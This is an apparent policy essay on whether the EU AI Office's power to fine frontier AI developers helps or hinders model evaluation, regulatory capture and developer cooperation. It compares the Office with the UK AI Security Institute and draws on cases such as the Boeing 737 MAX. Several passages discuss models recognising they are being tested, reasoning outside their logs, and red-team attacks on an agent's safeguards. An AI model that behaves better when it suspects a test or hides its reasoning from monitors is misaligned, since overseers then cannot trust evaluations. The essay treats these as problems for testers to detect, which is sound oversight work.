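A tester who types a hacking task into a model and records the result will often underestimate the model's ability. To succeed, the model may need the right tools, better instructions, many attempts and a lot of computing time. Mythos Preview, for example, completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, a tester with the budget for only two attempts would have had a 49% chance of seeing both fail. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can make a model look less dangerous than it is, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

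Testers also have to decide whether to count a model's refusal of a dangerous task as a failure. Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI counted refusals as successes in a test of GPT-6 Astra, on the assumption that the model could have done the task. A tester who counted them as failures could report a much less capable model from the same results.

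Compelled access helps a lot here. A "helpful-only" version of the model would remove most refusals, and the Commission can insist on enough speed and capacity for many attempts. It could also ask for the developer's own best results. If its testers scored much lower, they would know they were doing something wrong. But if the developer's testers had also underestimated the model, only skilled outsiders would notice. A friendly developer might tell the Commission's testers which tools and instructions work best.

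### Attacking the safeguards

Testers also need to attack the version that customers use. The Commission can demand to see how that version's filters work and examine each layer of protection separately, which saves a lot of time. It still needs skilled attackers, because legal powers can't supply ideas for attacks. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent worked only because its testers thought of combining two apparently useless flaws with another attack.

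A developer's willing help, like OpenAI's in its weekly meetings with AISI, matters most during repairs. The Commission can require a developer to reduce a risk, but it can't make the company's engineers volunteer their doubts about a fix or suggest where to attack next.

### Reading the logs

Testers can't tell from a score alone why a model succeeded or failed. The test software may have crashed, or the model may have found the answer in a file left there by mistake. Testers have to read the logs to find out, but an agent that works for hours can produce far more text than anyone has time to read. So they often use another AI model to search the logs, then check the passages it flags. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many methods of monitoring AI are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

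The Commission can demand a developer's records and also make its own, which makes its powers useful for this work. It also reserves the right to interview company staff during investigations and has set up a confidential channel for whistleblowers, according to Fortune (2026). A tip from an employee could be especially valuable to a small team, which might otherwise spend weeks reading the wrong logs.

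However, the law can't make the logs informative. A model like Astra can do some of its reasoning without writing it down, so the developer might hand over complete logs and still leave testers unsure why the model acted as it did. *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) argues that AI which nobody can monitor undermines legal accountability. Such AI would also undermine a regulator whose main advantage was its right to demand records.

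### When the model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real customer. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported in December that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. (An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends.)

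The figure leaves testers with very little to compare, though it doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 believed it was being tested or changed its behaviour. In 1,000 runs, only about 40 would contain no mention of a possible test, and those runs might be unusual in other ways. The model might also have suspected a test without writing that down.

Testers can try several things:

- They can make the test more realistic, or add and remove clues to see whether the model's behaviour changes.
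- They can compare its behaviour in tests with records of what it does for customers.
- They can look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, suppress them, and run the test again.

Testers can do the first with ordinary access, but they need the developer's data for the second and access to the model's internal state for the third. Compelled access may therefore be more useful here than in any other part of an evaluation. But the research is also difficult. Testers who suppress the wrong signals could damage the model's reasoning and mistake the result for its natural behaviour. The developer's researchers know how they trained the model and what their own tests look like, so they would start with a large advantage.

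### Borrowing skill

The Commission can appoint outside experts to run an evaluation, so the size of its own unit doesn't strictly limit its capacity. It also has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which had only recently held its first meeting when the Commission's powers took effect, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Panel members could help decide what to test and whether the results are convincing, but they shouldn't be counted as 60 extra full-time testers. The AI Office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, a post that had been open since at least 2024. His work will include model testing.

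The office can also pay contractors. It has offered €9 million for technical support, according to Wired-Gov's *Dispatch from Brussels*. This is less than two months of AISI's budget. Contractors can build and run tests, but the office's own staff must be able to judge their work, and some of what the contractors learn will leave with them.

Borrowing expertise from Britain looks more promising. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) found that the AI Office and AISI had overlapping mandates, and considered relationships ranging from close collaboration to complete separation. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain has argued for combining British technical expertise with the EU's legal power (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*). Virkkunen has also called for national AI safety bodies to cooperate more closely (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Pooling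 scarce specialists makes sense when governments can't match private salaries. The Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap* notes that people have made the same argument about financial supervision.

The Commission can use AISI's published findings, and the results on Astra would give EU officials many good questions to ask OpenAI. The unpublished findings would be more useful but harder to get. AISI obtained them through agreements with developers, who might share less if they expected the results to reach a regulator that could fine them. The Commission would also depend on AISI keeping its own access, so another White House request like September's would cut off both.

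### Making developers prove their case

Developers must test their own models and justify the remaining risks, so an AI Office official who couldn't run the experiments can still reject a report whose evidence doesn't support its conclusions. According to Mätzler, the August requests already took this approach.

A small team could also check a sample of a developer's evaluations. Suppose a developer submits ten, three of them seriously flawed, and the office picks two at random to repeat. It has a 53% chance of picking at least one flawed evaluation, or 71% if it repeats three. The developer wouldn't know in advance which ones the office would choose, so it would have a reason to do all ten properly. This works only if the testers are good enough to spot a flaw when they repeat an evaluation, but the office would need far fewer testers than if it repeated all ten.

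This is probably the best answer to the objection, though it doesn't help with dangers that the developer never thought to test for. Martino Lena adds that developers still set many of the standards they use to justify themselves, so extra experts would end up grading them by the developers' own criteria. Relying on a company's knowledge can also lead to regulatory capture, a danger familiar from the Boeing 737 MAX.

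### How many independent evaluators are there?

In July 2026 the AI Office held a workshop on how to judge whether outside evaluators are qualified and independent. It chose 20 organisations through a public call, and experts from 19 took part, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. This suggests that the field is small, though some good evaluators may not have applied. The published selection criteria covered experience and thought leadership but didn't mention independence, so some of the 20 may have close ties to developers.

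The office plans to score evaluators on both qualifications and independence, including whether a developer has financial, managerial or operational influence over them. This should help, because a developer can now choose a friendly evaluator and argue that nobody has defined independence. But strict scoring would also leave fewer evaluators to choose from. Evaluators learn by testing frontier models, which has usually required a developer's permission and sometimes its money. Many of the best evaluators have worked for a developer or could double their pay by joining one.

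The developers and the Commission will also compete for the same experts. Signatories of the Code need outside evaluators, and the Commission counts a recent contract with a developer against any expert it considers appointing. If OpenAI and Google hire most of the qualified firms, the Commission may struggle to find one without a conflict of interest.

Governments can increase the supply of evaluators by paying for research and training that developers don't control. The AI Security Institute says it has provided more than £15 million in grants, although these cover research on AI risks generally. The Commission could also give new evaluators experience by having them work under senior testers in its own evaluations. That would take some years to make much difference.

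### Can a weak check do harm?

Suppose one frontier model in five has a particular dangerous ability, and the Commission's testers would detect it in 30% of the models that have it and never raise false alarms. If they test a model and find nothing, the chance that it has the ability falls from 20% to about 15%. With testers who would detect it 90% of the time, the chance would fall to about 2%. A bank or hospital that hears only that "the EU tested the model and found no problem" can't tell these cases apart, and may drop precautions it would otherwise have taken.

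A compulsory check could mislead people more than a voluntary one, because they may assume that a regulator with such strong powers has seen everything. It could also take up time that safety staff would otherwise spend testing the model. Christoph worries that EU enforcement could produce paperwork that satisfies the law without generating useful safety information.

But the AI Act doesn't require the Commission to approve a general-purpose model before launch, so developers don't receive an official certificate to show their customers. The Commission can reduce the danger further by publishing how long its testers had, what access and how much computing power they used, and which risks they didn't examine. AISI did something like this when it ran out of time with Astra. Voluntary testing can mislead people just as badly if a developer advertises that a government has tested its model but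 leaves out these details.

A weak test can still be worth running if it sometimes finds a serious problem. It becomes harmful when a developer or customer takes more risks because of it, and the Commission has considerable control over that through what it publishes.

### Does legal power attract money and people?

The AI Office has grown as its powers have come closer to taking effect. *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) reports that the office had about 85 staff in December 2024, of whom only about 30 worked on implementing the AI Act. By mid-2026 it had more than 140. When the Commission proposed giving the office more responsibility for AI systems, it estimated in answers published by the Council of the EU that the work would need 53 extra full-time posts. A legal duty makes it easier to ask for money, but some of those people will work on chatbots and other products rather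 than frontier models.

Enforcement of the Digital Services Act (DSA), which is a few years ahead of the AI Act's, offers some evidence. The DSA enforcement team had more staff than the AI Office and years of experience in competition cases, Christoph writes. The DSA also allows the Commission to charge the largest platforms an annual fee for their own supervision. The AI Act has no equivalent fee for developers of general-purpose models, so the AI Office has to compete with the EU's other priorities for money.

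Poland's experience is less encouraging because the new AI regulator's legal powers didn't protect its resources. The draft law gave the regulator powers under the Act, but after pressure on the budget, a February 2026 version placed the unit that would do the regulator's daily work inside the digital ministry, according to the Blavatnik School of Government.

AISI became the stronger technical body without any power to fine, largely because the British government gave it money and freedom to hire. The AI Office's legal power probably helps it attract people who want to enforce rules, but it hasn't made up for slow hiring and lower pay. In 2027, the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units that enforce the Act. If it fills them all and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people, about 49 short of the 160 Pour Demain wants by 2030.

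## Would a regulator that can fine be captured by the industry?

The AI Office will probably be too soft on developers in some places, and it may already have been when it oversaw the drafting of the Code of Practice. Nobody has shown that the industry controls it. AISI has no rules or fines for companies to weaken, but they can pressure it more easily because they can withhold their next model.

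### Why a small industry can beat a large public

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees rather than the public. The best-known explanation is from 1971, when the economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation*, argued that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". (He never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter about it.)

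One of Stigler's examples was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Spread over about 200 million people, that was roughly $25 each, too little to make most people study oil policy or change their vote. The oil companies had billions at stake and could pay for lobbyists and election campaigns. Stigler thought voters would have rejected the quota in a referendum. But in an election they choose between candidates on dozens of issues at once, and a politician who refuses favours to ten industries faces determined opposition from all ten.

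He also looked at truck weight limits in the early 1930s, when railways were losing business to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, states set looser limits where farmers owned many trucks or where trucks threatened the railways less. His other main test, about why some occupations got licensing laws and others didn't, was much less convincing, because more than half the relationships he measured could have been due to chance.

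Frontier AI fits Stigler's theory of regulatory capture fairly well. A few developers would bear most of the cost of a strict AI Office, while the benefit, perhaps a slightly lower chance of a disaster, would be spread across the whole EU. Stigler expected an industry to do worse against organised opponents. Writers and publishers are organised on copyright, but the people whom an escaped model might harm don't know in advance who they are, and no trade association represents them.

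### Relying on the industry for facts

A regulator can also come to favour an industry because it knows little except what the industry tells it. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, models an agency that can't build its own expertise and learns only by monitoring a company's efforts to regulate itself. The arrangement under the AI Act is uncomfortably similar, since developers test their own models and the AI Office reads the results. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that technology policy in general has the same problem, because officials who recognise their own ignorance ask for help from the dominant companies, which have an interest in the answer.

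Too much information can weaken a regulator as much as too little. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how companies can overwhelm an American agency with complex material until hardly anyone else can follow its decisions. The Commission could create the same problem for itself by demanding years of records that its small testing unit has no time to read.

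American AI policy shows little sign of such flooding so far. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,664 public comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The study covers only formal comments, so it would miss companies' private attempts to influence officials.

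Withholding information seems to be the bigger problem, and the power to fine helps because a regulator that can punish false or incomplete answers depends less on what a company chooses to share. Some closeness between regulator and industry is also useful. Reiss (2012) argues that industry can help regulators avoid unintended harm, and that evidence rather than name-calling should decide whether a close relationship serves the public.

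### What would prove capture?

People allege capture far more often than they show it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, give the example of an 1892 letter in which a railway lawyer predicted that the new federal railway commission would come to share the railways' view. Scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture, but it shows only what one observer with a stake in the outcome expected.

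Carpenter and Moss want three things from anyone who alleges capture:

- an account of the public interest that others can challenge
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that could plausibly have caused an appreciable part of the shift

Under this test, showing that a company benefited from a decision or had a motive to influence it does not prove capture. The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* calls the definition "exceptionally demanding" and points out that even the editors' best American example, the board that once regulated airlines, is open to dispute. The editors accept that their definition may miss some real cases. Writing for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests a more practical way to define the public interest, based on what the legislature intended. For the AI Office, the question would then be whether developers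 had got it to apply the AI Act more weakly than the legislature intended.

Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than with no regulation, from weak capture, which reduces the benefits of regulation but doesn't eliminate them. They suspect that most regulators are weakly captured and that strong capture is much rarer. The distinction matters because critics often cite the risk of capture as a reason not to have a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, opposes a central government regulator partly on these grounds. But if developers persuaded an AI Office to drop half its evaluations, it would still carry out the other half. An industry may also use its influence to get less regulation, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. In that case, abolishing the regulator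 would give the industry what it wanted.

### What AI companies do

Most specialists in AI policy seem to worry about corrosive capture. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts from government, universities and civil society in early 2024, mostly in the United States. Most feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none. Only three interviews touched on companies using regulation to affect competition, which was Stigler's main concern.

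| Channel of influence | Interviews that raised it (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Managing what officials know | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

These numbers reflect what experts noticed and don't measure how well each channel worked. The researchers had shown the experts a list of possible channels, and they interviewed nobody who worked for a developer at the time. Most of the experts didn't think companies had already captured American AI policy. The experts also said much less about enforcement, probably because the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU weren't yet enforcing any rules for general-purpose AI.

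The industry lobbies heavily. In 2023 it employed 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI and accounted for 77% of senior European Commission members' registered meetings on the subject, according to figures Wei and colleagues collected. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. That is about three-quarters of the AI Office's starting budget, although the lobbying covered many other laws.

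*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of what it calls capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. Companies and governments most often justified them by saying that regulation stifles innovation. But the paper's list of mechanisms is very broad. One of the most common categories covers companies that break existing laws or interpret them contentiously, and a company that breaks a law hasn't necessarily captured a regulator. The researchers say they didn't try to measure the extent of capture.

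### Shaping the Code of Practice

The drafting of the Code is the best-documented European case. The Commission appointed 13 experts to write it, and about 1,000 participants could comment (Euronews, 2025). But model developers had their own workshops with the people leading the drafting. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, found that 15 American companies made up nearly half of those invited. About 350 other organisations had to submit questions through an app and hope their questions got enough votes. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

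Google, however, complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. They did, but the developers had more direct access. In an opinion piece, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the Commission of again giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process.

The companies got some of what they wanted. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be moved from the list of risks that developers must assess to an optional list, and the third draft did so. The same draft softened several copyright duties into promises of "reasonable efforts".

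The discrimination change comes close to passing Carpenter and Moss's test. It suited the industry, and two companies had asked for it. It's harder to show that the change was against the public interest, since someone could reasonably argue that discrimination depends mostly on how a customer uses a model and that other rules should deal with it. The drafters might also have reached that view by themselves. Weak capture is therefore plausible here but unproven. Strong capture doesn't fit the safety chapter, because the final version still requires outside evaluators, unredacted reports and protection for evaluators who publish.

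The influence extends to fines, because they depend partly on a developer's commitments under the Code. A company that gets a commitment weakened may also have a better defence against a fine later.

The Commission hired three organisations to help run the drafting of the Code, and Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, found that all three had ties to developers. One of them, Wavestone, received a Microsoft partner award while it was working on the Code. Insiders said the consultants handled meetings and summarised comments, which gave them less influence than writing the text but more than purely logistical work. An expert on public management told the campaigners that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest. The campaigners took their objections to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing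 EU's AI Code*).

### Supplying the tests, and threatening to leave

Developers can also influence a regulator by deciding what counts as safe. They publish their own safety policies, choose benchmarks and define the risks, often before officials have begun their own work. One expert told Wei and colleagues that companies' voluntary commitments had "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. This influence can continue after the rules are final. For example, the Code makes an exception to outside evaluation for "similarly safe or safer" models, and whether a model qualifies depends partly on which benchmarks count as relevant.

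Threatening not to sign the Code worked best while it was still a draft. Meta's top lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. A code that no leading developer had signed would have embarrassed the Commission, so the drafters had a reason to make concessions. Google eventually signed and Meta didn't. Now that the rules are in force, the threat is weaker, because a developer that refuses to sign must still obey the Act. To escape it, the developer would have to leave the European market and lose its customers there. It would lose less by delaying a new model in Europe, which might be enough to worry officials who want European businesses to have the latest technology.

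### Do jobs in industry make officials soft?

Officials who hope to work for a developer may hesitate to upset one. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became a shareholder in the AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the AI Act. Rishi Sunak, who set up AISI as prime minister, took advisory jobs with Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. AISI has also recruited senior staff from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of this movement is unavoidable, since few people learn to test frontier models outside the companies that develop them.

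The best evidence on whether moves between regulators and industry affect enforcement comes from Australian nursing homes. *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1992) studied the inspectors of these homes. Those who had been senior managers in the industry were less tough in their attitudes to enforcement, and those who hoped for an industry job were more likely to identify with nursing homes or sympathise with their difficulties. But neither the inspectors' attitudes nor their career histories explained much about how toughly they enforced the rules in practice. The researchers concluded that restricting moves between regulators and industry was a flawed policy.

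One worrying result was that the tougher inspectors were more likely to leave over time. An agency could therefore become more lenient without anyone changing their mind or doing a favour for a future employer.

The study offers only limited reassurance about hiring former AI company staff. An evaluator who joins an AI company might earn ten times as much, which was not true of a nursing-home inspector who moved into management. An evaluator also has more discretion, because deciding whether a model's safeguards are adequate is harder than checking whether a home has enough nurses.

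### The FAA and the Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has stronger powers than the AI Office. It can fine manufacturers, and no new type of airliner can carry passengers in the United States until the FAA has certified its design. It still came to depend on Boeing to check much of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The US House transportation committee published the results of its investigation in September 2020.

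American law allows the FAA to delegate certification work to a manufacturer's employees. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing unit that did this, and an FAA office of a few dozen oversaw them. According to the Transportation Department's inspector general, the FAA first delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, and judged the outcome catastrophic. At least four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about this result, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency.

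Boeing had a financial reason to avoid closer scrutiny of the MAX, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training. In 2016 a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual, and the agency agreed, unaware that Boeing had made the software much more powerful. Boeing also surveyed its employees who acted for the FAA that year, and 39% of those who answered perceived potential undue pressure.

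The committee also criticised the FAA's managers for siding with Boeing against their own engineers on other safety questions. After the first crash, an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash happened about three months after the analysis.

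Only some of this was capture. The FAA couldn't act on a test result it never saw, and Congress had encouraged it to delegate. The managers who overruled their engineers fit Carpenter and Moss's definition better. But the agency's legal powers were not enough, because it had delegated so much of the work of finding out when to use them.

A developer's staff run most of the tests that the AI Office reads about, although the AI Act doesn't let them approve a model on the Commission's behalf. A developer that has signed the Code also chooses its own outside evaluators, which have some reason to be lenient if they want another contract. The Code forbids retaliation for publishing findings, but a developer can hire a different firm next time and say it did so because the new firm was cheaper.

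In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and allowed it to fine managers who interfere with their work. The AI Office could likewise check outside evaluators itself before a developer relied on them, and its planned scoring of evaluators would be a first step.

### Testers who need the next model

Supporters of regulators that can fine can reply that voluntary testers are at least as vulnerable to capture. Suppose a testing body expects to see ten more models from a developer, and publishing a damaging report would raise the chance of losing them all by 20 percentage points. On average, it would lose access to two models by publishing. Even a tester who cared only about public safety might soften the report to keep that access.

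Little is public about whether AISI's and CAISI's agreements let a developer delay or edit a report. METR, an American research group that tests models, has provided clearer evidence. In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required review and approval of the text, a condition that hadn't applied to METR's other published reports. Readers can't tell from this whether OpenAI removed anything.

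AISI has been more willing to publish unwelcome findings than the theory would predict. It published an embarrassing report in August, after which OpenAI still let it test Astra, and another unwelcome finding in late September, when its access to new models was already in doubt. AISI's reputation probably gives it some protection, because a developer that dropped it after a bad report would seem to have something to hide. A small private tester has no such protection and may also need the developer's money.

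### Which is more exposed?

A regulator that can fine is more exposed to lobbying over rules and penalties than a body that relies on voluntary access, because it has rules to interpret and penalties to set. A developer that persuades the Commission to interpret Article 55 narrowly could save itself years of work, whereas AISI has no such rule to reinterpret. The Commission also has more ways to be lenient without anyone noticing, since it can settle for modest commitments, set a low fine or never order an evaluation.

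Voluntary testers are far more exposed than a regulator to developers' threats to leave. A developer can stop cooperating with AISI and lose almost nothing directly, but it would have to give up European sales to escape the Commission. Voluntary testers also depend more on developers for information, although the AI Office would lose much of this advantage if it relied on company reports and seldom used its power to look inside a model. The two differ less on staffing, since both need people with experience at AI companies and can lose their best staff to those companies.

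The remedies differ as well. Moss and Carpenter's suggestions include independent experts and officials whose job is to argue against the prevailing view. The Commission could appoint someone to argue against each settlement before agreeing to it, and publish its reasons for settling. It could also publish records of its meetings with developers in a form that outsiders can trust. In *Uncovering Big Tech's hidden network*, Silva, Vranken and Bank accused people at EU competition workshops of hiding their ties to technology companies. It later turned out that many had disclosed those ties and that the Commission had left the details out of the documents it released.

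More basically, AISI needs a written right to publish. An agreement could give the developer a fixed period, say 30 days, to fix security flaws and point out errors, after which AISI could publish without the developer's approval. This would prevent the developer from quietly editing the report, though it could still refuse to share its next model.

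## Do fines make developers less willing to cooperate?

Fines probably make developers more careful about what they tell a regulator, but they can also give developers a reason to admit violations. Companies in other industries have reported more of their own violations when they feared punishment for hiding them and expected leniency for confessing. The EU can punish developers for hiding violations, but it hasn't clearly promised leniency to those that report them.

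A developer has a reason to show the AI Office less than it shows AISI. If it shares an embarrassing test result with AISI, it risks an unflattering report, but the AI Office may use the same result as evidence for a fine.

### How a developer might hold back

- **Sharing the legal minimum.** The developer answers the questions it must and stops volunteering drafts, doubts and failed experiments. The clearest sign would be a developer that gave AISI or CAISI material it kept from the AI Office.
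- **Sending lawyers.** Engineers stop talking to testers directly, and lawyers check every answer. Replies would get slower and narrower, and nothing like OpenAI's weekly meetings with AISI in 2025 would take place in Brussels.
- **Testing less.** A company can't hand over a result it never produced. Published system cards might describe fewer tests, or a leaked message might tell staff not to write things down.
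- **Staying out of the market.** The developer releases a model late in Europe, or never. This is the easiest to see, though a company can have several reasons for a delay.

Developers can be guarded even when they don't face fines. OpenAI's legal staff insisted on approving METR's report on GPT-5 in August 2025, though METR can't fine anyone. To show that fines make developers more guarded, one would need evidence that they became more so after August 2026, or that they are more guarded with the Commission than with organizations that can't fine them.

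The AI Act partly guards against reduced testing by requiring developers of the most capable models to test them. But a developer could run all the standard tests and still avoid unusual experiments that might reveal something new.

### The day-care experiment

People who worry about fines often cite *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. Parents were supposed to collect their children by four o'clock, and a teacher had to wait with any child whose parents were late.

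For four weeks the researchers only counted late pickups. Six randomly chosen centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for each child whose parents came at least ten minutes late. The other four centres had no fine. Twelve weeks later the six centres dropped the fine without explaining why, and the researchers kept counting for another four weeks.

| Average late pickups per centre per week | Before the fine | During the fine | After the fine |
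|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness roughly doubled at the centres that introduced a fine and stayed high after they dropped it. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two main explanations and couldn't say which was right. Parents may have feared something worse, such as the centre expelling their child, until they learned from the fine that the worst they faced was a $2.70 charge. Or they may have seen the teacher's waiting as a favour they shouldn't abuse, until the fine led them to see it as a service they could buy, and they kept seeing it that way after the fine ended.

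These parents were fined less than 1% of the monthly fee, whereas a developer could be fined hundreds of millions of euros and then face a demand to withdraw its model. The researchers accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. A French city later fined parents for late pickups, and the number of late pickups fell. The city based the fine on the length of the delay and the parents' income, explained to parents how lateness affected the staff, and could exclude a child as a last resort.

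The idea of a spoiled favour fits the people inside a company better than the company itself. Some of the engineers who helped AISI attack OpenAI's safeguards were probably glad to do it because they cared about safety. If a regulator used such meetings to collect evidence, those engineers might give it only what the law required. That's plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it.

The explanation about what parents feared suggests that a fine's effect depends on what people expected. American paper mills obeyed more after small fines, probably because they learned that the regulator was willing to punish at all, while the parents may have learned that punishment was milder than they had expected. A first fine of €20 million will make developers take the Commission more seriously if they think it will never fine anyone, but it might reassure them if they are afraid of losing the European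 market.

### What pilots get for reporting mistakes

For half a century, American aviation has tried to get people to report mistakes even though its regulator can punish them. The effort began after an airliner crashed into a mountain in 1974 and the investigation showed that people in aviation weren't sharing information, according to *NASA ASRS Reports*, a guide from the pilots' association AOPA. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain six weeks earlier.

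The FAA set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and soon asked NASA to run it. Pilots, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which removes identifying details. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA will not ask NASA for a report that could reveal someone's identity, and NASA has never breached a reporter's confidentiality. The FAA also can't use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents.

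If the FAA learns about a violation from another source, it can still act. It may record the violation, but it won't fine the person or suspend their certificate if:

- the violation was accidental
- it involved no crime or accident and didn't suggest that the person was unqualified
- the FAA hadn't found the person in violation during the previous five years
- the person reported it to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the time when they knew or should have known about it.

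AOPA notes that pilots often file reports to protect themselves from FAA fines and suspensions. If the FAA gave up those penalties, pilots would have one less reason to report.

Directly copying NASA's reporting system for pilots wouldn't work for frontier AI. NASA can keep one pilot anonymous among hundreds of thousands, but there are so few frontier developers that readers of a report could often guess which one had lost control of an agent. The system's protection is also limited to accidental violations, and a developer that gave its testers too little time may have done so deliberately to save money.

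The separation between NASA and the FAA would be easier to copy. The AI Office both receives reports of serious incidents and investigates developers for possible fines, so a developer has to report its mistakes to the office that could penalize it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* raises a similar concern about Britain, arguing that AISI should stay out of regulation because becoming a regulator would threaten its status as a trusted technical body.

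### Discounts for companies that confess

Since the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for companies that report their own violations. If a company finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it within 21 days, fixes it and meets some other conditions, the agency drops the punitive part of the fine, though it can still recover the money the company saved by breaking the rule. A company that found the violation by chance can get 75% off the punitive part. Repeat offenders and companies whose violations caused serious harm don't qualify.

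*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under this policy if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, and if they had legal immunity for what they disclosed. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that reported themselves later improved their compliance, and that regulators shifted their attention elsewhere. Some of these companies may have been planning to improve anyway, so the policy may not have caused all of the improvement.

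However, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, found that the violations companies reported under the policy were typically minor, often to do with paperwork. A developer could similarly report a late document to look cooperative and keep quiet about a dangerous test result.

EU competition law offers a bigger reward, since the first member of a cartel to report it can escape the fine entirely. This works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. A developer that hides a bad test result has no fellow conspirators, but its employees, outside evaluators and sometimes victims could expose it. Hugging Face had good reason to investigate who had attacked it, so OpenAI couldn't have relied on keeping that incident secret.

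### Why cooperation may depend on a threat

The political scientist John Scholz explained in a 1984 article, *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, why a company and a regulator might both want to cooperate and still fail to. Suppose a developer can be open or evasive, and the regulator can be flexible or strict. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the developer's first and the regulator's second. Higher numbers are better.

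| | Flexible regulator | Strict regulator |
|---|---|---|
| **Open developer** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Evasive developer** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the developer and the regulator meet only once, the developer does better by being evasive whatever the regulator does. The regulator does better by being strict, since it can easily punish an open developer for what the developer reveals. Each ends up with a payoff of 2, although both would get 3 if the developer were open and the regulator lenient.

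Repeated meetings can change this. Suppose the regulator is flexible until the developer evades a question, and strict ever after. Over ten meetings, an open developer gets 30. A developer that is always evasive gets 4 once and 2 nine times, or 22 in total, so openness pays. (The end of the relationship can cause trouble, because a developer that knows which meeting is the last has no future punishment to fear.)

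If the regulator had no penalties and could only respond strictly by sending a letter of complaint, the evasive developer would get 4 in each of the ten meetings, or 40 in total, and openness would no longer be the better strategy. A penalty that the regulator rarely uses doesn't help much either. If it is strict in only half of the nine later meetings, the evasive developer can expect 31, slightly more than the open one.

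Developers also have reason to evade if the regulator punishes them for being open. An open developer facing a strict regulator gets a payoff of 1, which is less than it would get by evading. The regulator therefore needs to make a credible threat against evasion and convince developers that it will treat openness leniently.

AISI got a lot of cooperation from developers without penalties, probably because its expert help made openness worthwhile for them. The relationship would look more like Scholz's game if a test were about to delay a major launch.

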